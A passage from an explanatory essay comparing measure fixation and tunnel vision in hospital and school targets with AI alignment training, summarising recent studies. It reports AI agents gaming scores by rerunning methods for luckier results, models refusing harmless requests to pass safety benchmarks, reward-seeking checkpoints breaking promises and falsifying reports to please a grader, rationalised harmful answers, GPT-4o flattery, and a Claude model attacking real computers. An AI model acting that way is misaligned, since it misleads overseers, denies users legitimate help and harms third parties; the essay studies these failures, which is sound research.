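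*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, tests these predictions fairly directly. In the study, AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 did the developer's work. They looked for ways to train ten alignment failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests.

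Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, and saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the questions.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 60 per cent of the gap on each of three benchmarks gives a geometric mean of 60 per cent, while closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent gives only 43 per cent, despite a higher ordinary average of 63 per cent. If one benchmark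 doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero.

The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Chen and colleagues used two audit measures to check whether behaviour had really improved. One was a further benchmark for each failure, hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures.

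The other was Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents a situation to provoke the bad behaviour and talks with the tested model for up to five turns. A judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The same methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Measure fixation alone cannot explain these results, but some of the hidden benchmarks were more independent than others. The hidden test for power seeking used other games from a collection the agents were already training against. The hidden test for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, was a different kind of task in which the model used tools. The Petri audits are stronger evidence because Chen and colleagues did not use them to choose the methods. However,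 the audits tested for the same behaviour the benchmarks measured, and a single Claude model acted as both auditor and judge.

### One benchmark is not enough

Chen and colleagues also ran the search with one benchmark at a time. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark the agents were optimising. It closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on a third, where the model became easier to trick than before training.

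They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised a different benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed 69, 24 or 79 per cent of the gap on its team's benchmark, depending on the team. Each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on the tests that team had not optimised. Like the pupils in Koretz and colleagues' district, the models improved on one test of a skill but not on others.

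Optimising a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing too much. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a benchmark of harmful requests, so Chen and colleagues set a minimum share of harmless requests that models had to answer. On one benchmark, the methods that broke this rule closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for those that kept it. One model answered only 6 per cent of the harmless requests, against a minimum of 58 per cent.

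A model that refuses everything has tunnel vision by the two-question test, because it does refuse harmful requests more often but is no longer useful. The winning methods that stayed within the limit show measure fixation, because their improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same behaviour. Both patterns appeared in the same experiment.

Higher scores did not always mean better behaviour, even with several benchmarks. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods that had all raised the benchmark scores but came from different places in the ranking.

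| Method | Deception, audit score (lower is better) | Prompt injection, audit score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method improved the benchmark scores but made the model more deceptive in the audit. From there to the middle of the ranking, methods with better scores also produced better behaviour. From the middle to the top, audit results improved little or not at all. The score gains in the upper half of the ranking may therefore reflect measure fixation, but four methods for each failure are too few to distinguish this from real progress that had slowed.

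In another run, Chen and colleagues made the agents propose only unusual methods. For sycophancy, the winning method scored higher on the benchmarks than the ordinary run's winner but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training.

### What did the models lose?

Every method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Knowledge scores held up or improved in eight of the ten runs, and mathematics scores in seven. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

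Each drop was within its margin of error, but all ten runs dropped, which suggests a real effect. If training had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of ten falls in ten runs would be one in 1,024. The runs are not fully independent, because they used only five starting models, but counting each starting model once still gives a chance of only one in 32. The real drops may also be larger than the reported ones, because methods with the biggest measured drops failed the check and could not win.

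The study measured instruction-following, so the drop is not strictly tunnel vision. But losing ten points usually didn't stop a method from passing, so the agents had little reason to avoid the loss. In the shared files, one agent recommended a technique as an easy way to "buy back capability margin".

Losses on anything the study did not measure could have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues warn that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not test, and Anthropic's summary mentions political bias as one failure the study did not cover.

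Fixing one alignment failure can also worsen another. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, working on all ten failures at once. They rejected any method that made any of the failures significantly worse. The best method closed 65 per cent of the gap, close to the released Opus 4.8's 72 per cent. This time the Petri audit was itself the target, so it could no longer serve as an audit measure.

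### Does good behaviour spread?

The best evidence for the optimistic answer is a June 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as law, health and engineering, to train fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5 per cent of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all of it on ordinary tasks.

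Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested both models on 53 evaluations built separately from the training data. Some came from OpenAI, including HealthBench, which members of the same team had helped write. The trained model scored higher on 44 of the evaluations and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

A further test used only conversations about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, for example, it scored 40 per cent for honest behaviour, against 14 per cent for the comparison model. Another test left out health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

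The reward seems to have caused the improvement. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations.

However, part of the gain came from the model refusing more requests. On the alignment evaluations, it refused 23.9 per cent of requests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the comparison model. In everyday conversations, it refused 2.7 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent. The everyday rate is still low, but it is nearly twice the comparison model's, and a person whose harmless request is refused may see that as a loss.

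Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions that both had answered, to separate better answers from more refusals. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the evaluations measured traits it had been trained on, and these account for most of the gain. The average gain on the other 13 was 0.06. The two models scored practically the same on two of those 13, which test for scheming and for deception in the model's reasoning, so any overall gain on them probably came from refusals.

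The result is still hard to reconcile with the fixed budget of effort that Wang and Huang assume. The model also did at least as well as the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

The study's implications for training against a few scores are less clear. Its target was broad, with fifteen traits in twelve fields, and even the health-only conversations narrowed the topic but not the behaviour being rewarded. The difference from Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark runs suggests that breadth matters, but the two studies also used different models and methods, and nobody has varied the number of traits alone.

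### Does one alignment score predict another?

If good behaviour came from one general disposition, a model that did well on one alignment test should do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The average rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was only 0.107, where 1 means that two evaluations put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

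A single underlying factor accounted for 28 per cent of the differences in scores, compared with 15 to 21 per cent when the scores were shuffled at random. A common disposition seems to underlie the scores, at least among these models, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. This means a good deception score is weak evidence about whether a model is sycophantic.

Even tests of the same behaviour can give different results. Scores on two benchmarks for reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, were not strongly correlated, so a developer who relied on only one might draw the wrong conclusion about a model's reward hacking.

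A weak correlation between tests is compatible with the gains on 44 evaluations, because the correlation describes how existing models differ, while the training experiment shows what one change does to a model. Similarly, serving breakfast at school could improve most pupils' reading and arithmetic even if the best readers are not the best at arithmetic.

Alignment scores were also poor predictors of how small models would respond to a flawed reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for bad ideas, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more the models pandered to these users than to others.

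They compared this with the models' earlier results on seven safety benchmarks in three settings, giving 21 correlations. Only three were significant, and in one of these the models with safer scores pandered more. The clearest success was a sycophancy benchmark that correlated at −0.87 with harmful advice in one setting. A score may therefore be a useful warning about closely related behaviour but of little use for other behaviour.

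### When a later reward conflicts with the training

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this for a different kind of alignment training in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. In the last stage, an AI judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

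The results were mixed even before any conflicting reward was introduced. The trained models cheated less than the original model on written tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful", but about as often on programming tasks that nobody could pass honestly. On a separate honesty test, they lied less after the early stages of training, but once the judge began to reward their answers, they lied almost as much as they had before training.

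Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of new tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat at programming, even when they still earned rewards for following the constitution on other questions. On the written tasks, though, they cheated less than the original model did after the same training.

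In a second experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The models with a constitution learned to do this nearly as often as the original model. Their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply (for example, because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon") before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. The training made the models refer to their rules more often but did not make them much better at following those rules under this pressure.

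The experiments used only one small model, with a partly artificial constitution and deliberately bad rewards, but they suggest that training can improve a behaviour in one setting and do little for it in another. Neither the optimistic answer nor pure measure fixation fits this result well.

### Does the model behave well for the grader?

All the evidence so far concerns what models do. But Smith's definition of measure fixation refers to the "pursuit" of success as measured, and a model could pursue the grader's approval while doing everything right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

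Reward-seeking and measure fixation can occur separately. If the grader is accurate, a reward-seeker behaves well and deserves its score. Measure fixation can also occur in a model that has no concept of a grader. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells a case in which OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so ChatGPT began to mention them constantly. The model could have learned to do this without knowing why mentioning goblins raised its score.

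Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents written as if the grader's preference were already known. Stating the preference in the prompt might have made a capable model suspect a test.

They did this with two copies of the same model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. The other learned the reverse. Suppose the first copy then uses single marks 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The difference of 50 points measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over the leaders'. The difference would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the leaders.

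Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The change was much smaller when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

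They then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish its task.

| Share of promises broken | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even though this went against its developer's stated wishes. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

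Tests on models whose motives the researchers already knew give the method some support. They trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified the right party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. It also detected more reward-seeking in two models that another organisation had trained to cheat. On a question of coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one of these models and from 2 to 15 in the other.

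The finding about promises comes from a single training run on short tasks, and reading the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The late checkpoint also didn't have good alignment scores, since it broke most of its promises before reading any of the documents. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends on the grader, but not that training against alignment scores produces reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues fear that safety training might then teach such a model only that graders reward honesty in certain situations, but they did not test this.

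### Why good scores cannot rule out fixation

Suppose one model tells the truth because it is honest, and another because it expects the grader to reward the truth. As long as the grader does, both give the same answers and get the same score. Training doesn't push the second model to change, because it already gets full marks.

A good score on a test tells a developer little if both kinds of model would probably pass it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that a model is of the second kind, and both kinds would pass an honesty test 95 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance is still one in five. But if the developer tested the model in a situation it didn't recognise as a test, where the second kind would be honest only half the time and the first kind still 95 per cent of the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 12 per cent.

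A new benchmark can show whether a model has only learned the style of an old one, as happened in Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark runs. It doesn't help detect a model that recognises tests in general and behaves well in all of them. Their hidden benchmarks and audits are therefore much stronger evidence against the first kind of fixation than against the second.

Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including 16 evaluations based on real user conversations, which a model is less likely to recognize as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, while the average for the other 37 evaluations works out at about 11.5. The smaller gain might mean that the model behaves better when it notices a test, or that ordinary conversations leave less room for improvement. Either way, some of the improvement carried over to realistic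 use.

### The developer's failure and the model's

A developer can have tunnel vision while its model shows measure fixation. Both seem to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had started to flatter them.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and it believed that the changes as a whole had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up was supposed to indicate a useful answer, but the model had learned to earn it with flattery too.

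Measure fixation describes the model better than tunnel vision does. Users really were more pleased and honesty suffered, but this would be tunnel vision only if a pleasing answer belonged on the list of dimensions. It belongs there only if OpenAI would want it even when it was no more useful. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", which suggests that it would not.

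The developer made a different mistake, tunnel vision. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, OpenAI's evaluations before release did not detect the problem. The company had asked its human testers to look at tone and style, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of them said the model seemed slightly off, but trials with users had gone well and OpenAI released it. The company focused on what it was measuring and gave too little weight to a warning about something it was not measuring.

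OpenAI had also tested several changes to the model separately. In the company's early assessment, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. This explanation did not come from an experiment that removed one change at a time.

Anthropic described a similar gap in its own testing after some of its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents. Khursheed and colleagues mention one in which a Claude model kept attacking real computers because it had wrongly reasoned that they were simulated. Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

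Developers can show measure fixation too. In Chen and colleagues' study, automated researchers took the developer's role and cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent retrained and retested the same method to try for a luckier score. Honest researchers who try about 150 methods and report the best also benefit somewhat from luck, because the highest score will usually include some. In both cases the score overstates the improvement, even though the model has not exploited the test.

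## Which remedies work on one and not on the other?

Adding an indicator for neglected work can reduce tunnel vision, and using a measure that is harder to satisfy with empty actions can reduce measure fixation, but neither remedy does much about the other problem. Weaker incentives reduce both problems, but performance also improves less. In public services, most remedies are supported only by argument. Researchers have tested several similar remedies in AI training, and these limited the damage but did not prevent it.

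### The 2001 table of remedies

Goddard and Smith rated eleven techniques against nine side effects (Smith's eight plus complacency), giving a plus where they expected a technique to help and a minus where they expected it to do harm. Only two techniques have a plus for every side effect: involving staff at all levels in the scheme, and using indicators flexibly instead of relying on them alone for control.

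The other remedies involve trade-offs. "Seek to quantify every objective" has six pluses and one minus, keeping only a few indicators has one plus and four minuses, and measuring patient satisfaction has three of each. Year-on-year targets counter complacency but encourage managers to hold back this year.

The signs are based on the judgement of two experienced researchers, not on trials. Goddard and colleagues had already included most of the techniques in their 1998 paper, but left their relevance to the new NHS framework for further research. A plus also doesn't show how a technique works. The table below sorts the main remedies, and some from AI training, by mechanism.

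| Remedy | Tunnel vision | Measure fixation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators for neglected work | Helps | Little effect | Argument and individual cases |
| Measures that empty actions cannot satisfy | Little effect | Helps | AI experiments |
| Weaker incentives | Helps | Helps | Theory, and some evidence of the cost |
| Staff involvement and shared norms | Some help | Probably more help | Argument |
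| Uncertainty about which work will count | Helps for work on the list | Little effect | Theory |
| Uncertainty about how work will be measured | Little effect | Should help | Argument |
| A new test every year | Little effect on untested subjects | Should help | Trials of the pay rule only |
| Leaving out rubric criteria at random | Little effect on missing qualities | Some help | AI experiments, mostly single runs |
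| Grouping rubric criteria | Helps if the groups also name harms | Helps | AI experiments with repeated runs |
| Adding people's overall preferences | Helps | Could make it worse | One AI experiment, on chat |

### More indicators

In 2003 a parliamentary committee reported on a large hospital that had met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to Bevan and Hood, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. An indicator for delayed follow-ups would have exposed this neglect and given managers a reason to avoid it.

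But a longer list still has gaps. English hospitals at the time received star ratings based on about 50 kinds of target. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between these ratings and the quality of adult critical care. A hospital with the top rating could still have a scandalously poor service.

Long lists of indicators cause problems beyond the burden of collecting the data. In the 1998 interviews, a health authority finance director told Goddard and colleagues that there were too many indicators even before the government added new ones. He thought nobody could do well on all of them, so people would waste time trying to work out which was the "real" one. If they succeed, the other indicators stop mattering and tunnel vision returns.

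The effect on measure fixation depends on whether staff have time to spare. Suppose the council in the roads example starts paying the same bonus for clear drains as for mended potholes. Crews with no limit on their effort clear twice as many drains as before, but they tip just as much gravel. If the new indicator counts visits to drains, they will also make some pointless visits. Crews limited to two units of effort stop tipping gravel, because every hour now has a better use, and go back to one unit of mending and one of drains. In either case, crews would keep using tricks that take no time, such as changing when a pothole counts as reported.

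Adding more measures of the same work can reduce measure fixation, because a trick that satisfies one measure may fail on another. For example, Chen and colleagues' models improved on hidden tests after training against several benchmarks, but hardly improved after training against one.

### Better measures and audits

If the council stops counting holes filled with gravel, crews stop filling them that way but still neglect the drains when time is short. Similarly, when Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger grader, their medical models' answers earned undeserved credit less often but still became wordier.

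"Audit" can mean checking the records or checking the work, and Bevan and Hood describe both. Inspectors found evidence that a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Checking records in this way catches misrepresentation but not the use of a hello nurse, because the hospital's records are accurate.

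Catching measure fixation requires an audit measure, such as a patient survey. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially got 90 per cent of emergency patients through within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in an independent survey said their visit had been that short. Two years later, the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure was 77 per cent. Some of the gap may come from patients misjudging how long they waited. The rise in the survey figure suggests that some of the improvement was real.

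Bevan and Hood complained that nobody audited the figures systematically, and suspected that ministers preferred not to look. However, audits cost money, and it can be hard to know whom to penalise. For example, Goddard and colleagues point out that a manager may alter a time that a nurse recorded truthfully.

Bevan and Hood also recommend unannounced visits. These could help with both problems, because an inspector can look at work that no indicator covers and staff can tell the inspector what they know. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip-off from staff. Visits are therefore promising, but nobody has compared hospitals that had them with hospitals that did not.

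### Weaker incentives and shared norms

A weaker incentive reduces every response to the indicator. In the roads example with limited effort, halving the bonus halves the gravel and the loss of work on the drains, but it also halves the extra mending the council wanted.

Weak incentives can lead to much longer waits for patients. Bevan and Hood compare England with the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments did not publish star ratings or tie rewards and penalties to them. In March 2003, hospitals in England reported virtually no patients waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. England's figures came from the hospitals being judged on the targets, so they may understate its waits. Even so, weak incentives probably left many patients elsewhere in the United Kingdom waiting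 longer.

Smith suggested that where output is hard to measure, a service could give its indicators less weight and rely on values that staff share with the organisation. He called this "clan" control, and the NHS worked roughly this way for many years. Shared values should protect better against measure fixation than against tunnel vision, as the roads example suggested.

People may abandon such values when rewards are strong. Bevan and Hood argue that honest managers who see others gain from tricks learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and start using tricks themselves. Bevan and Hood had examples of honest and dishonest behaviour in the NHS but no way to estimate how many people had changed.

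### Involving staff

Goddard and Smith recommend involving front-line staff mainly as a remedy for measure fixation. A nurse could have told the designers of the five-minute target that a greeting would satisfy it. Goddard and Smith also expect that choosing indicators locally would reduce both measure fixation and tunnel vision, because local staff know which work matters most.

Their example is a scheme in which 26 intensive care units shared data on patients' outcomes, after top-down attempts had failed. It shows that clinicians will supply data to a scheme they consider their own, but not that they will neglect unmeasured work less or avoid tricks to improve their figures. In the 1998 interviews, one hospital's medical director showed the opposite attitude. The hospital had to classify complaints one way for the NHS's central managers and another way for the local health authority. The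 director thought this was pointless and proposed to save five hours by making the figures up.

Involvement could also backfire, because staff have an interest in choosing indicators that are easy to meet. It would also teach everyone involved what is measured. Many of the junior doctors whom Goddard and colleagues interviewed knew little about the indicators, and doctors can't aim for an indicator they don't know about.

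### Keeping staff uncertain

If staff do not know what will count, they have less reason to concentrate on one thing. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled this with two tasks, where only the worker knows which is easier.

Suppose a clerk can process 11 claims or answer 10 letters in a day, or do half of each. At £2 apiece, claims alone bring £22 and an even split brings £21, so the clerk ignores the letters. The employer cannot fix this by paying more for letters, because he does not know which task the clerk finds easier. He announces that one task will pay £3 and the other £1, and that he will toss a coin at the end of the day to decide which. Claims alone now bring either £33 or £11, while an even split brings £21.50 or £20.50. A clerk who dislikes risk will choose the split, even though it pays £1 less on average.

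An opaque scheme puts more risk on the agent, who may want compensation for it. Ederer and colleagues nevertheless identify conditions under which it is better than any transparent scheme they consider.

The coin toss reduces tunnel vision between claims and letters, but it doesn't stop the clerk from neglecting a third task not on the list. It doesn't reduce measure fixation either, because if the clerk can close a claim without reading it, he earns as much for doing that as for handling it carefully, whichever way the coin falls. To discourage that, the employer would have to make the measure uncertain, for instance by sometimes counting closed claims and sometimes checking whether the decisions were right.

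Bevan and Hood propose making monitoring less predictable. A government could publish in advance how it will choose what to check and release the details afterwards, just as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Their strongest evidence is that doctors reported many hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured emergency waits. Random dates would have made both tactics harder.

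Bevan and Hood did not test their proposal, and the finance director's remark about the "real" indicator suggests that staff who face an uncertain scheme may put their effort into finding out how it works.

### One test for pay and another for information

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) proposes a way to pay teachers that makes coaching for a particular test less useful. The scheme compares each pupil with others who started at the same level. If a pupil finishes ahead of 60 per cent of them, the teacher gets a score of 60 for that pupil, and the teacher's pay depends on the class average.

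Only the pupils' ranking matters, so the test can be completely different every year. A government that tracks scores over time has to keep its tests comparable, which usually means keeping the format and many of the topics. Teachers then learn what to expect, as they did with Test B in Koretz and colleagues' district. To find out whether pupils are learning more over the years, the government would use a second test with no consequences for teachers. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, argues more generally that one set of tests can hardly serve both purposes.

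The proposal targets measure fixation. A teacher who cannot predict the test format has more reason to teach the subject, and the second test serves as an audit. But if the test that determines pay covers only reading and maths, teachers still have a reason to take time from science. The proposal does counter the neglect of some pupils, because every pupil's rank counts, whereas a bonus for each pupil who reaches a pass mark can lead teachers to concentrate on those just below it.

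Two trials have tested the pay rule. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to different pay schemes. Paying for percentiles worked better than paying for a class's average score or average gain, and pupils throughout the class benefited. In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023) compared paying for percentiles in Tanzania with a simpler scheme that paid for reaching several levels of proficiency. Both schemes raised scores among weak and strong pupils, although percentiles have the advantage in theory.

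These trials compared ways of turning scores into pay. They did not compare a new kind of test with a familiar one, so the part of the proposal most relevant to measure fixation remains untested.

### Leaving out criteria at random

In AI training, a developer can easily vary what counts toward the score thousands of times. Yang and colleagues did this with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random share of the rubric's criteria from the score at each training step, always leaving at least three. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly.

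A model does not dislike risk as the clerk does, so the method must work in some other way. If half of the criteria count at each step, an answer worth 4 points on one criterion and an answer worth 1 point on each of four both average 2 points. But the first gets either 4 or nothing, while the second usually gets between 1 and 3. The training signal is therefore noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion, which may slow the learning of tricks aimed at that criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established finding.

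They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and had a stronger grader mark its answers to separate test questions. The table shows averages from late in training.

| Share of criteria left out | Medicine: stronger grader's score | Medicine: criteria that only the training grader accepted | Science: stronger grader's score | Science: criteria that only the training grader accepted |
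|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Leaving out some of the criteria made undeserved credits less common, so it reduced measure fixation, but it did not stop the decline in the stronger grader's score. In science, that score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were left out and 16.4 points when half were. In medicine, leaving out 60 per cent gave a worse result than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

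The medical gains are small enough to be luck. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they trained a four-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria left out. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent with no criteria left out. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

A rubric often contains several versions of the same requirement, and a trick that satisfies one will satisfy the others. If each of two duplicates has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest gain came from the medical model that had two runs with each method, and comparing the other run of each would have given a loss of 1.1 points.

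None of this should help with a quality that the rubric leaves out, since every random selection comes from the same rubric.

### Grouping criteria

With an ordinary rubric, an answer can miss the criterion that matters and make up the points on easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in that group.

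Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric has six criteria worth one point each. Three concern the urgent decision, such as telling the parent to see a doctor today, and three concern the baby's comfort. An answer that omits only the advice to see a doctor scores 5 out of 6 when each criterion is scored separately. When the criteria are scored as two groups, it scores 3, because missing one urgent criterion loses the credit for all three.

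Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. To see what the scoring rewards, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed.

| Edit to the answer | Separate criteria | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a medical item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
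| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Naming an item without analysing it is an easy way to satisfy a criterion. Grouping removed the reward for this, so it works on measure fixation. The failure clauses work on tunnel vision because they added a harm that the original criteria did not mention, needless tests, and penalised it. Harmless rewording changed the scores by about one point, so the smallest differences mean little.

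The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model three times with each kind of scoring. They tested the resulting models on criteria that doctors had written and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly or buried it in text.

| Training | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Separate criteria, shorter answers | 27.1 |
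| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered a little over a third of the loss, and simply grouping the original criteria did nearly as well. It also raised the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics slightly more than separate criteria did. But the groups' points are still added together, so the model could raise its score by adding material, and its answers became more than three times as long during training.

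Letting the grader read the whole list and give one overall mark worked as well as ProRubric. This is perhaps the closest test of Goddard and Smith's advice to use indicators flexibly, although an AI grader is a poor stand-in for a hospital manager. The study also tested a penalty on how far training could change the model, which is comparable to weakening the incentives. The penalty restored the score on the doctors' criteria only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

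### Recovering qualities the rubric misses

Xia and colleagues tested one remedy for qualities with too little weight in the rubric and another for qualities with none. Both remedies build on the researchers' five dimensions, which include following instructions and communication style.

Giving each dimension equal weight made the model worse, though it seems the obvious answer to the first problem. Suppose several answers to a question score between 0.78 and 0.82 for following instructions and between 0.2 and 0.8 for style. A plain average would rank them almost entirely by style. Xia and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that each dimension varied equally among the answers, and then averaged them. On a chat test late in training, the model scored 72.5 per cent with this method, compared with 67.4 with the ordinary rubric, 64.8 with the plain average and 69.5 in the better of two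 Rubric Dropout runs. At the end of training, its answers were 13 per cent shorter than with the ordinary rubric. In medicine, where the rubrics were already more balanced, the method did about as well as Rubric Dropout.

Rescaling cannot help a dimension that has no criteria. To cover such dimensions, Xia and colleagues used a reward model of people's overall preferences, which may reflect qualities that nobody wrote into the rubric. Their method predicts the preference score from the rubric's dimensions and treats the remainder as an extra dimension. If the predicted score is 6 and the actual score is 8, the answer gets credit for the 2-point difference.

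| Reward | Chat test score, late in training |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.4% |
| Preferences only | 77.1% |
| Rubric plus preferences | 78.1% |
| Rescaled rubric plus the unexplained part of preferences | 79.6% |

Most of the gain came from using preferences at all, and isolating the unexplained part added about 1.5 points. The chat test measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, which gives training on preferences an advantage. Xia and colleagues did not try the method on science or medicine because no suitable preference models were readily available.

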